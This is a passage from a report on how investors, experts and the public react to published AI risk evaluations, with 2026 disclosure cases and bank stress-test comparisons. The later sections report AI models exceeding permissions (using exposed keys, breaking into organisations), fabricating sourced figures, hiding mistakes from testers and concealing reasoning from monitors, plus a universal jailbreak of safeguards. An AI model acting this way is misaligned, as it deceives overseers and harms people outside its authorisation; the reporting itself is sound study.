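| Random surcharge | About 50% | 56% |
| Leak of answers about risk, patience and generosity | About 50% | 42% |
| Leak of age, gender and income | About 50% | 34% |

With a vague probability, the threat of a leak lowered AI use by 14 to 22 percentage points compared with the surcharge. Vagueness didn't reduce AI use when the cost was a surcharge. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people given a range may assume something close to the worst case. The personalised basket would then have almost no financial advantage, and a feeling of betrayal would be enough to make people reject it. Participants said they would feel more betrayed by a leak than by a surcharge, but the experiment didn't isolate betrayal as the cause. The 14-point difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.048), and the researchers acknowledge that the sample may have been too small to detect moderate interactions.

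If the result carries over to evaluation reports, a developer that calls a risk "possible but unlikely" could lose customers who would have accepted a stated risk of 30%. This seems most likely when customers would see the harm as a breach of trust. But the experiment used a fairly wide range, and a narrower one might have had less effect.

Participants could then bid for a label that guaranteed no leak in a second round. The label was worth at most 15 coins, the difference between the baskets. People who had chosen the AI basket bid 17.7 on average, and the others bid 13.6. Erlei and colleagues take this as evidence that people will pay for certainty, but bids could range from 0 to 30, so random bids would have averaged 15. The changes in bids are better evidence. People who learned that their data had leaked raised their bids by about 3 to 4 coins, while those who had drawn the surcharge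 hardly changed theirs.

### Experts who estimate biological risk

A biologist or security specialist who reads a test score still has to estimate how much it changes the probability of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, gave this task to 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises their answers.

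Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then gave new estimates for 13 hypothetical results about AI capabilities. The median expert estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Readers like these need to know about safeguards as well as capabilities, which supports Bowen and colleagues' case for reporting results from before and after mitigation together.

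GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimated a similar proportional increase, using a risk model that breaks an attack into stages. If AI raised the share of science undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and a separate study found that AI significantly helped with planning an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The risk model drew partly on expert interviews and a forecasting survey, so it isn't a fully independent check on expert opinion.

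These studies measured what people expected to believe after a result, which may differ from what they believe once it arrives. Most of the institute's participants thought that AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The experts had put the risk at about 1.5% if this happened. Yet when the institute later surveyed another group, for a project that began in August 2025, the median was again 0.3%. The participants and the exact question were different, and some people may not have known about o3's result or may have expected safeguards to work. Still, the comparison is a reason to be cautious about using hypothetical answers to predict how readers will react.

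### Forecasters who saw a real result

That later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, followed forecasters as real evidence arrived. It questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about an uplift trial before its results were known. In the trial, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models from mid-2025, some without their biological safeguards.

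| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Novices who completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters came closest, but the differences between the forecaster groups were not statistically significant. This is modest evidence on whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much a given AI capability would help with, for example, one step of a cyberattack. Participants in a 2026 workshop still considered that question open, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). Predicting a trial's outcome is easier than making such an estimate, because the trial's result is soon known.

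In the first survey, the 77 forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change was reasonable, because the success rates reflect only about nine successful participants in total and newer models were already overtaking the ones tested.

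The spread of estimates also narrowed. The middle half of forecasters gave answers from 0.005% to 1% in the first survey, and Parry and colleagues found much narrower ranges in the second. But by then the forecasters had also seen one another's predictions, and no comparison group saw only the trial's results, so some forecasters may have moved towards the group without learning anything more about biology.

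*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which experts estimate a model's effect on risk individually, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. Researchers could separate the influence of a test result from that of the discussion without much difficulty by showing the experts the result before the first round and measuring the spread of their estimates before and after the discussion.

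### People who disagree about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute also recruited 22 people with sharply opposed views on AI risk for an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

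The journalist Dylan Matthews noted that participants encountered a huge amount of new information and opposing arguments, but their beliefs did not change dramatically. He concluded that the disagreement didn't come from a lack of information or exposure to other views. The result fits that conclusion, but it also fits the theory that people can interpret the same evidence differently when they disagree about what produced it. Rosenberg and colleagues selected participants who disagreed with each other, so the result provides little evidence about how far a typical group of readers would converge. The study measured beliefs about a distant outcome and did not test any choices.

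Even if the two groups had agreed completely about the evidence, their estimates might not have moved closer. Suppose both accepted that a test was eight times as likely to raise an alarm if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. An alarm would multiply both groups' odds by eight, raising the concerned group's estimate from 20% to 67% and the sceptics' from 0.12% to about 1%. The gap would grow from 20 percentage points to 66. If the test raised no alarm, both estimates would fall and the gap would shrink.

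The same arithmetic applies to the biology survey, in which forecasters received reassuring news and all their estimates of the risk were small. If every forecaster had cut their estimate by a third, the range in percentage points would also have narrowed by a third, but the ratio of the highest estimates to the lowest would not have changed. An alarming result could similarly have widened the range. A study of how widely estimates vary should therefore report ratios as well as percentage points, and should test bad news as well as good.

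### The general public

The public usually hears about evaluations from headlines. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes three online experiments that Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues at the University of Zurich ran with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits.

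In the experiments, headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about it but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms such as bias and disinformation. In every case people worried more about the immediate harms. The published summary does not give the size of these effects. The results contradict the fear that warnings about extreme dangers reduce concern about other harms, at least in what people say just after reading. They are weaker evidence about how governments or newspapers divide limited money or space among different dangers.

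Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people to see whether they might lead people to act. They found that messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The researchers work for organisations that want more public pressure for AI regulation, so they were looking for messages that would create it. A message can mobilise people without making their beliefs more accurate.

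Trippenbach and colleagues say existential risk did poorly in their message test because people avoid thinking about death, struggle to grasp exponential growth and have no personal connection to the danger. They cite separate psychological research for each explanation, but their test did not compare them. If personal connection matters most, a report that a model can break into the software used by the reader's bank might do better than a general warning, even though both describe severe risks.

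Evidence from people who choose to hear about AI risk is less useful. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk about a book that argues superhuman AI would kill everyone. Before the talk, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment at about 50%, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Kestin and Soares told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may explain part of the gap, but the audience had also chosen to attend. Only 89 of about 180 people completed both surveys. A survey of people who had read a system card would have the same problem, because those readers probably differed from everyone else before they read it.

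### An experiment on real evaluation reports

None of these studies showed people the same real evaluation result in different forms, and few measured everything needed to separate people's beliefs from their attitudes to risk.

| Study | Beliefs | Spread of beliefs | Choices | Risk attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erlei and colleagues, simulated market | Number of bad systems | None reported | Use of AI, earnings | Self-rating |
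| Erlei and colleagues, data leaks | Chance of a leak | None reported | Use of AI, bids for a label | Choices between lotteries |
| Forecasting Research Institute, hypothetical results | Chance of an epidemic | Medians only in the summary | None | None reported |
| Parry and colleagues | Chance of an outbreak | Narrowed | None | None reported |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Chance of a catastrophe | No dramatic movement | None | None reported |
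| Neuroscience News, headlines | Concern about AI risks | None reported | None | None reported |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Response to messages | None reported | None | None reported |

A better experiment could give participants the published system card of an older model that an outside laboratory later tested. Participants would estimate the chance that the laboratory found the model dangerous, and would earn more for accurate estimates. Because the researchers would already know the laboratory's finding, they could measure accuracy as well as agreement, although the finding would not settle the model's true risk.

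Before reading anything, participants would give a first estimate and choose between lotteries for real money, to measure their attitudes to risk. Each would then receive a private clue that is right 70% of the time. The researchers would randomly assign them to one of five groups: no report, a pass/fail result, a band, a score with its margin of error, or the same score with an account of how the testers elicited the model's abilities. Half of each group would also see other participants' estimates, to separate the effect of the report from the influence of those estimates.

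Participants would then give a second estimate and decide how many of ten tasks to hand to the model. For each task they handed over, they would gain money if the laboratory had found the model safe and lose money if it had found the model dangerous. In the dangerous case, each task would also take money from a charity, to represent harm to outsiders. The researchers could then see whether a more detailed report makes participants' beliefs more similar, whether it also makes their choices more similar, and whether it raises the total payoff after subtracting the charity's losses. They would need to repeat the experiment with at least one reassuring and one alarming report.

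Another version could vary who appears to have written the report. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) contains the raw data from an experiment of this kind, in which 635 Chinese adults saw a mock social-media post about an AI risk, attributed to one of six sources, including scientists, governments, AI companies and an AI system. The data cover trust, fear and how credible people found the post. Adding a choice with money at stake would test whether a more credible source also changes what people do.

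Detecting a difference in the spread of readers' estimates may take more people than many researchers expect. If estimates roughly follow a bell curve, a study would need about 65 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that a report halves the variance, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a one-fifth fall in variance would take about 630 per group, or more than 3,000 people for the five versions of the report. An online panel could supply that many members of the public, but a study of security specialists or professional investors could probably detect only large effects.

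## What followed the publication of results in 2026

Experiments let researchers control what people see, but the stakes are small. In 2026 developers published alarming results about real models, and governments, investors, rivals and critics had to decide how to respond. These cases can show that a particular reaction occurs, for instance that some readers take a developer's warning as advertising, but they can't show the effect of an average report. The best-documented disclosures attracted attention because the findings were severe, while a routine system card leaves little reaction to trace. Researchers also can't observe what would have happened without the report, and in 2026 there was often a leak, a product launch or a fall across the whole stock market in the same week.

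### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a risk report alongside the long system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that can find and exploit software flaws with little human help. Anthropic didn't offer the model to the public, but gave selected firms early access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software first.

By withholding the model, Anthropic signalled that it considered the model dangerous, even to people who hadn't read the card. thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, was among those who believed the warning, because the company had publicly demonstrated numerous bugs and had won the cooperation of the biggest technology and security firms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less impressed. In remarks quoted in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), he called "fear-based marketing"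 probably the most effective way to justify keeping AI in the hands of a few trusted people. The bugs and the partners are good evidence that the warning was true, but they don't answer Altman's charge, because a true warning can also sell a product. However, Altman's own company was about to release a competing model.

Even people who accepted the card's figures disagreed about their meaning. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its "best-aligned model to date". Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, replied that Anthropic had only trained away the visible signs of a deeper fault. A better score is reassuring if training removed the cause of the bad behaviour, but it is a bad sign if training taught the model to hide that behaviour. Such disagreement about what produced the evidence can push readers' beliefs apart. Drake Thomas of Anthropic answered that the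 card had been fairly clear that such methods would not be enough for superintelligent AI, and added that his own drafts had been blunter.

Three days after publication, Anthropic (2026) amended the risk report. Among other changes, it clarified that testers had tried to defeat one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. Readers who saw only the first version may still think the monitoring passed a broader test than it did.

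Responses varied across the US government. Transformer reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had met the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary, and that the National Security Agency, which carries out electronic surveillance, was reportedly using Mythos Preview. CISA, which helps protect civilian networks, reportedly had no access. According to Xataka's *El folleto para salir a bolsa de Anthropic incluye 94 páginas*, the Commerce Department made Anthropic switch off two models, Mythos and Fable, worldwide in June.

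The system card was not the only cause of all this, because officials were already in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the government had banned the company from federal agencies because it refused to let its AI be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had also labelled it a supply-chain risk.

Firms in Project Glasswing got access to Mythos Preview, while everyone else got only the documents. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines whether early access strengthened defence. Firms in China and Russia, including Huawei and Kaspersky, could not obtain the model at any point. Their exclusion predates Mythos, so it can't have been a response to Anthropic's test results. They are still an imperfect comparison group, because Chinese firms also had weaker alternatives. On ExploitBench, a test of cyber skill, the Chinese model GLM-5.2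 scored 21.4 and Mythos Preview scored 57.2. Comparing firms with and without access measures the effect of having the model, but not the effect of the system card, which both groups could read.

### GPT-5.5 and a fix that nobody outside could check

Later in April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards meant to make it refuse worrying cyber requests from anyone OpenAI had not vetted. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI also found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the safeguards, after six hours of expert work.

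OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem, and that outside testers it had brought in confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. AISI could not run the tests it needed to verify this. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, while accepting that the new safeguards might well work.

The value of the missing check depends on how good each tester is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the repaired safeguards still have a universal jailbreak, and that testers hired by the company would find it 40% of the time. A clean result from them would lower the chance to 37.5%. If AISI would find it 90% of the time, a clean result from AISI alone would lower it to 9%. AISI said it had not verified the final version, so readers at least knew they had only the weaker evidence.

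Published results also conflicted on how GPT-5.5 compared with Mythos, the model that Anthropic had withheld. AISI rated GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks, and Transformer judged it about as good as Mythos, or slightly worse, at carrying out an attack. On ExploitBench, however, GPT-5.5 scored only 40.7, far below Mythos. Defenders kept a large advantage if ExploitBench is the better measure, but if AISI's tests are, withholding Mythos gave them only a few weeks before the public could use a similar model, whose safeguards AISI had already broken once.

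Attackers also learned from AISI's finding that a universal jailbreak had existed and that experts had needed only six hours to find it. Unlike customers and investors, attackers don't react in public, so the case can't show whether any of them tried harder as a result.

### GPT-6 Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI disclosed the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra in two stages. In August, it said that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" and would slow its work on the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, just before the release.

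The August statement gave defenders an early warning but no probability. A developer can truthfully say it cannot rule something out whether it thinks the chance is 5% or 95%. Customers who assume the worst when a risk is vague, as some participants in the data-leak experiment may have done, would have held back unnecessarily if the later tests had cleared the model.

Staged disclosure also makes reactions hard to measure. Suppose readers put the chance of a Critical rating at 20% before August and at 70% after the first statement. The September confirmation then raises it to 100%. A study of reactions in September alone would capture only 30 of the 80 percentage points by which the two statements raised it.

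OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical cyber rating, so that rating was not a reliable guide to which models the company would withhold. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that in late September OpenAI held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within limits and persisting when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 was more persistent than earlier models. OpenAI did not say in its explanation how far short the model fell.

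That autumn, Amodei said that the industry needed to slow down and submit its models to outside evaluation, and Altman endorsed the idea. Jensen Huang dismissed warnings of extinction as "doomsday narratives", but he had a commercial reason to play down the danger because his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI developers use. President Trump called worries that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax". It is unclear how much of this was a response to Astra's rating or the delay of GPT-6.1, because OpenAI's models had also broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test that summer, Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models, and a former researcher at both companies had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

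### Smaller findings, published sooner

In September OpenAI described a new system of "misalignment reports", which would let it publish individual incidents without waiting for a longer document. Engadget summarises the first six. In one, a model looking up earnings figures for a California county used an exposed access key without permission. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up and attributed them to a legitimate source. In another, an agent could not provide the web citation its task required, so it uploaded its own answer to the internet and cited that. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly left instructions for later versions of itself on how to hide mistakes from testers.

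OpenAI said it made the change because its existing process led it to publish such findings less often than it wanted, and because it thought decisions about the pace of AI development should draw on evidence that outsiders can examine. It also said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

An incident proves that a behaviour can happen, so other developers know what to look for, but customers can't infer from it how often to expect the behaviour. Six incidents would be alarming in a thousand runs and much less so in a hundred million. Faster publication can also distort the trend. Suppose a developer has 100 incidents in one quarter and publishes 10% of them, then has 50 in the next and publishes half. Readers see the number rise from 10 to 25 while the true number halves. The developer could prevent this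 mistake by stating how many runs it examined and deciding in advance which incidents it will publish.

Publishing quickly can also make reports less accurate, as the early corrections to the Mythos risk report suggest. A short report about one incident is easier to correct than a system card, but readers who have moved on to the next incident are less likely to see the correction. Some of the information in the new reports was also old. OpenAI employees had already described at a conference how the company's models used a software repository as a message board, so anyone measuring the response to the reports would have to separate out what readers already knew.

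### The share prices of security firms

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses an event study to measure how share prices responded to major AI model releases. It compares each share's return around a release with the return predicted from its trading 250 to 30 days earlier. The shares that had been most sensitive to AI outperformed the least sensitive ones around the releases. Since a system card normally appears with its model, this result combines the market's response to a better product with its response to news of the product's dangers.

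Shares in security firms fell on 27 March, eleven days before Anthropic published the Mythos card, after an unsecured data cache exposed details of the model. By 15:15 GMT, five security firms were down by between 5.4% and 8.3%, an average of 6.2% (ShareCompare, 2026). The S&P 500 index of large US companies fell by about 1% that day, according to ThreatCluster's *Cybersecurity Stocks Plummet Amid Anthropic's AI Model Leak* (2026), and AllMind's *Cybersecurity stocks plunge as Anthropic’s ‘Claude Mythos’ leak sparks AI fear* reports that geopolitical worries were weighing on markets. The market-wide fall explains only a small part of the drop in security shares, since subtracting it leaves about 5%, or a little less if security shares usually swing more than the market does.

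Investors could believe that Mythos was powerful and still disagree about what it meant for security firms. Customers may need those firms less if AI finds software flaws cheaply, but more if attackers get the same tool. Kumaresan's *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (2026) reports that analysts at the investment bank Stephens took the second view, that AI like Mythos may increase cyber threats. Analysts at another bank, Berenberg, thought the leaked functions were not new in principle. In April, after Anthropic had announced the model, Ramaswamy's *CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks Are Underappreciated AI Cybersecurity Bets* recommended buying security shares, citing a series of recent hacks as well as Mythos. A fall in security firms' share prices therefore doesn't show whether investors thought the model was safe or dangerous.

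An earlier fall in security shares suggests that fear of competition played a part. On 20 February Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, a tool that scans software for flaws, and the shares began to fall within minutes. By 24 February CrowdStrike had lost nearly 17%, Okta 13% and Zscaler 11%, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026). The news was of a product rather than a dangerous-capability result, yet the losses were at least as large as those in March.

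*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) covers other Anthropic news from the same period, including an event on 24 February. Trading volume rose well above normal for the service firms that the news seemed to threaten, by 0.73 on a logarithmic scale, but it also rose by 0.70 for the control group. Most of the extra trading therefore can't be attributed to those firms' exposure to AI. The study describes its results as exploratory.

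The March leak also makes it harder to measure the response to the April system card, because investors had already acted on part of the news.

### Warnings to investors

Investors became a direct audience for Anthropic's safety warnings when the company decided to sell shares to the public. On 26 October, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before such a sale, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages cover risk factors, compared with 38 pages in the filing by SpaceX, a rocket company that also owns an AI developer.

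Companies have a legal reason to list every possible danger. As Xataka points out, an investor who loses money will find it harder to sue if the company had warned of the risk in writing. A general warning is therefore weak evidence that a developer is unusually risky. Suppose a reader puts the chance that a developer is unusually risky at 20%, and thinks that every risky developer and 95% of the others would warn of catastrophic harm. Reading such a warning raises the reader's estimate only to about 21%.

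Readers disagreed about what the 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's IPO filing meant. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that this was "not an ordinary technology risk" but a question of governance with consequences for society. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi wrote that the filing considerably understated the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as routine.

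More specific admissions are more informative. In a draft IPO filing seen by Reuters, Anthropic said that models' possible awareness of its evaluations significantly limits its ability to assess their safety (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* highlights a warning that the company's measures of progress may lag, so it might notice a major acceleration only afterward. Both statements give investors a reason to put less weight on reassuring results in a system card. But the passages that reporters quoted were mostly about incidents and the limits of testing, so investors would still need the system cards to compare models' capabilities.

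The filing also revealed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a new model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft. This could lower an investor's estimate of the danger, because the company was willing to wait, or raise it, because the existing protection had not been good enough. A delay can also hurt profits by postponing revenue and helping competitors.

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) later described break-ins by four models during tests and said that Anthropic had not disclosed them before. The filing gave details such as the length of the sessions, which lasted 10 to 34 hours. A researcher who treated the filing as the first news of the break-ins would look for a reaction about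 three months too late.

### What insiders told reporters

On 24 November Axios, drawing on more than two dozen sources, published an account of unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI that neither company had planned to release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that some models had concealed how they reached their answers or had produced misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Sources said testers had found some systems difficult or at times impossible to control, and some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models.

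Politicians responded the same day. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage.

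Anthropic had already voluntarily published information about an unreleased model. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic used its latest risk report, in August, to raise its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". The company also said it had no plan to release a system it called Model 2. SiliconANGLE adds that Anthropic considered Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, but a smaller advance than Mythos Preview had been.

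In the planned report, the company chose the wording and gave readers a risk band and a comparison with a known model. The unplanned report contained the opinions of people who had reason to speak to a reporter and were probably more worried than their colleagues. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees, so two dozen sources may represent a small minority, although only some employees would have seen the tests. The two accounts need not conflict, because "low" does not specify a probability, and an employee might agree with Anthropic that the chance of disaster is 1% but find that intolerable.

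Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 offer price on the day of the Axios report, but the report was not necessarily the cause. The shares had already dropped about 10% on 20 November, their second day of trading, when Nvidia lost about 6% and other chip stocks fell, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). An unusual provision had allowed current and former employees to sell about 300 million shares immediately, as Hindustan Times' *The blame game has begun over Anthropic's turbulent trading debut* explains. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* discusses further sales by insiders, the cost of data centres and competition from cheaper models.

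Anthropic's shares had missed a rally in other AI shares that followed Huang's return as Nvidia's chief executive on 23 November, so something particular to the company may have been holding its price down. Employee sales could explain this just as well as fear of its models. An event study requires an estimate of how the shares normally behave. The study of model releases used about 220 days of earlier trading for this estimate, but Anthropic's shares had traded for only three full days.

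## Evidence from bank stress tests, report cards and software flaws

Researchers have studied disclosure in other fields for much longer. US regulators have published stress test results for large banks since 2009, some states began publishing death rates from heart surgery in the early 1990s, and security specialists have long argued about when to announce a software flaw.

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would still have enough capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) to keep lending. Like a dangerous-capability evaluation, it assesses harm that hasn't happened yet, and investors, rivals and the public all see the same published result.

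### When hiding a weak bank helps

*Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2013) models how much a regulator should publish about a bank. The bank owns an asset whose value depends on a part the regulator can forecast and a random shock. If the bank's cash ends up below a critical level, it suffers a further loss, for example because its depositors panic. The bank can avoid this risk by selling the asset to investors, who pay its average value given what the regulator has published. The regulator commits to a reporting rule before it sees any results.

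Suppose the critical level is 100, and banks with forecast values of 120, 90 and 70 are equally common. The shocks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25, so banks that keep their assets fall short 21%, 66% and 88% of the time. If the regulator publishes nothing, investors offer the average, 93. A bank that sold at 93 would be certain to fall short of 100, so none sells.

| What the regulator publishes | Banks that can sell for at least 100 | Share of all banks that fall short |
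|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 58% |
| Exact forecasts | Those at 120 | 51% |
| A high or low grade | Those at 120 and 90, and a third of those at 70 | 20% |

Under the third rule, banks with the high grade are worth exactly 100 on average, so investors break even and the strong banks in effect insure the weak ones. If the strongest banks were worth 140 instead of 120, the average of all banks would be 100 and the regulator should publish nothing. Every bank could then sell and none would fall short. Publishing exact forecasts would still leave 51% short, because the strong banks would no longer insure the weak ones (the Hirshleifer effect). Goldstein and Leitner conclude that disclosure is unnecessary in normal times but some is needed in bad times.

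The regulator can give the high grade to only some of the weak banks. To choose among them, it should divide each bank's chance of falling short by the number of points it lies below 100, and favour the banks with the highest result. Here that is 6.6% per point for banks at 90 (66%/10) and about 2.9% for banks at 70 (88%/30), so the banks at 90 come first. With other kinds of shock the order can reverse, and the best rule then gives the high grade to the strongest and weakest banks but not to those in between.

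Strong banks may refuse to take part if they know their own strength. If a bank loses 50 by falling short, a bank at 120 won't sell for less than about 109. The regulator can then give the high grade to only about half of the banks at 90 and none at 70, and 39% of banks fall short. When strong banks differ in strength, the regulator generally needs several grades. Goldstein and Leitner also find that a regulator may do well to restrict what banks reveal, because a strong bank has reason to publish its own results and ignore the harm to weaker banks.

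Very little of this argument carries over to dangerous capabilities. A high grade makes a weak bank safer because the bank can sell its asset at a better price, but it brings a dangerous model more users without making it any less dangerous, and outsiders bear the harm. The closest AI case would be a developer that needed investors' money to finish its safeguards and would lose that money if a bad result came out first. Even then, a regulator could arrange the funding without misleading customers.

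### What investors learned from stress tests

In the first US test, in 2009, supervisors examined the 19 largest bank holding companies, which held about two-thirds of the country's bank assets. Ten needed more capital, $75 billion in total, which was less than the $100 billion to $200 billion forecasters had expected. In *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010) compared the share returns of the 18 banks with traded shares to the returns predicted from the wider market's movements, over three days around each of four events. The first figure in each cell of the table weights all banks equally, and the second weights them by market value.

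| Event in 2009 | Banks that turned out to need capital | Banks that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement of the test | −1.2% / 1.2% | −1.3% / −0.4% |
| Explanation of how officials would use the results | 24.6% / 16.8% | 1.9% / −0.1% |
| Publication of the method | −3.9% / 2.4% | 3.2% / 0.5% |
| Publication of the results | 12.8% / 10.1% | 3.1% / −2.2% |

The explanation came in February, more than two months before the results, yet only the shares of banks that would turn out to need capital rose sharply. Investors had evidently worked out which banks were weak, but not how weak, because the shares of banks with larger capital gaps did worse in May once Peristiani and colleagues adjusted for investors' expectations. This second finding is less secure than the first because it rests on 18 banks and uses the February returns as a proxy for expectations. Together, the findings suggest that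 a pass/fail result would have told investors almost nothing new, but that the size of the gap did give them new information. Investors in an AI developer may likewise guess that its newest model has crossed a cyber threshold, but not by how much.

The largest movement in the table followed news about what the government would do after the test. In February, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke indicated that the government wouldn't use the test to nationalise banks, and the Treasury set out the terms on which it would supply capital. An AI developer could likewise state in advance what it will do if a model crosses a threshold.

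However, bank investors in 2009 knew that public money was available to cover any capital shortfall. Goldstein and Leitner think the main purpose of publishing the results was probably to make that guarantee credible. A developer that publishes an alarming result has no such backing, so its investors may react much worse.

When the regulators published their method in April, shares in the next fifty largest banks, which they hadn't tested, fell 3% to 5% relative to the market. Peristiani and colleagues suggest that the details helped investors estimate how those banks might fare. Published methods could have a similar effect in AI by letting outsiders apply one developer's test to another's model.

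Average share-price movements can hide how much investors learn from stress tests. If one bank's shares gain 3% on its results and another's lose 3%, the average is zero even though both results were news. *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2015) therefore measured the size of each movement and ignored its direction. Across nine publication dates from 2009 to 2015, the movement in tested banks' shares differed from what the overall market's movement would predict by an average of 2.75%, compared with 1.52% in ordinary periods. For large untested banks, the difference was 2.38%, compared with 1.80%. The results were therefore partly news about the whole industry. Among untested banks, those whose shares usually moved with the tested banks' shares reacted most.

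Whether the market's reaction to the 2009 stress test results looks unusually large depends on the period used for comparison. Tested banks' shares moved by about 9.5%, which was not significantly more than the 6.5% that was usual in the turbulent months before, but far more than the 2.7% that was usual in the months after. Any study of AI developers' shares in 2026 would face the same difficulty, because alarming news arrived almost weekly that year.

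Flannery and colleagues also looked for the harms that theorists had predicted, and found no sign that public results had replaced private research. The banks tested since 2009 gained about four more analysts each than other large banks did, and forecasts of their earnings became no less accurate. The analysts' disagreement didn't change significantly, although in theory a more precise public signal should have reduced it. This is a weak test of the theory, because the analysts were forecasting ordinary quarterly earnings, while the stress tests concerned a severe recession.

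The tested banks also didn't borrow less from other banks, as they might have if publication had stopped banks from insuring one another. They didn't shift their lending away from the types of loan that the Federal Reserve judged more harshly than they did. But nearly all of these stress test results came out in calm years when few banks failed, and Flannery and colleagues warn that a crisis might look different. The findings are most useful for predicting how professional investors will react to AI evaluations. Share prices don't measure harm to people outside the market, which is the main concern with dangerous capabilities.

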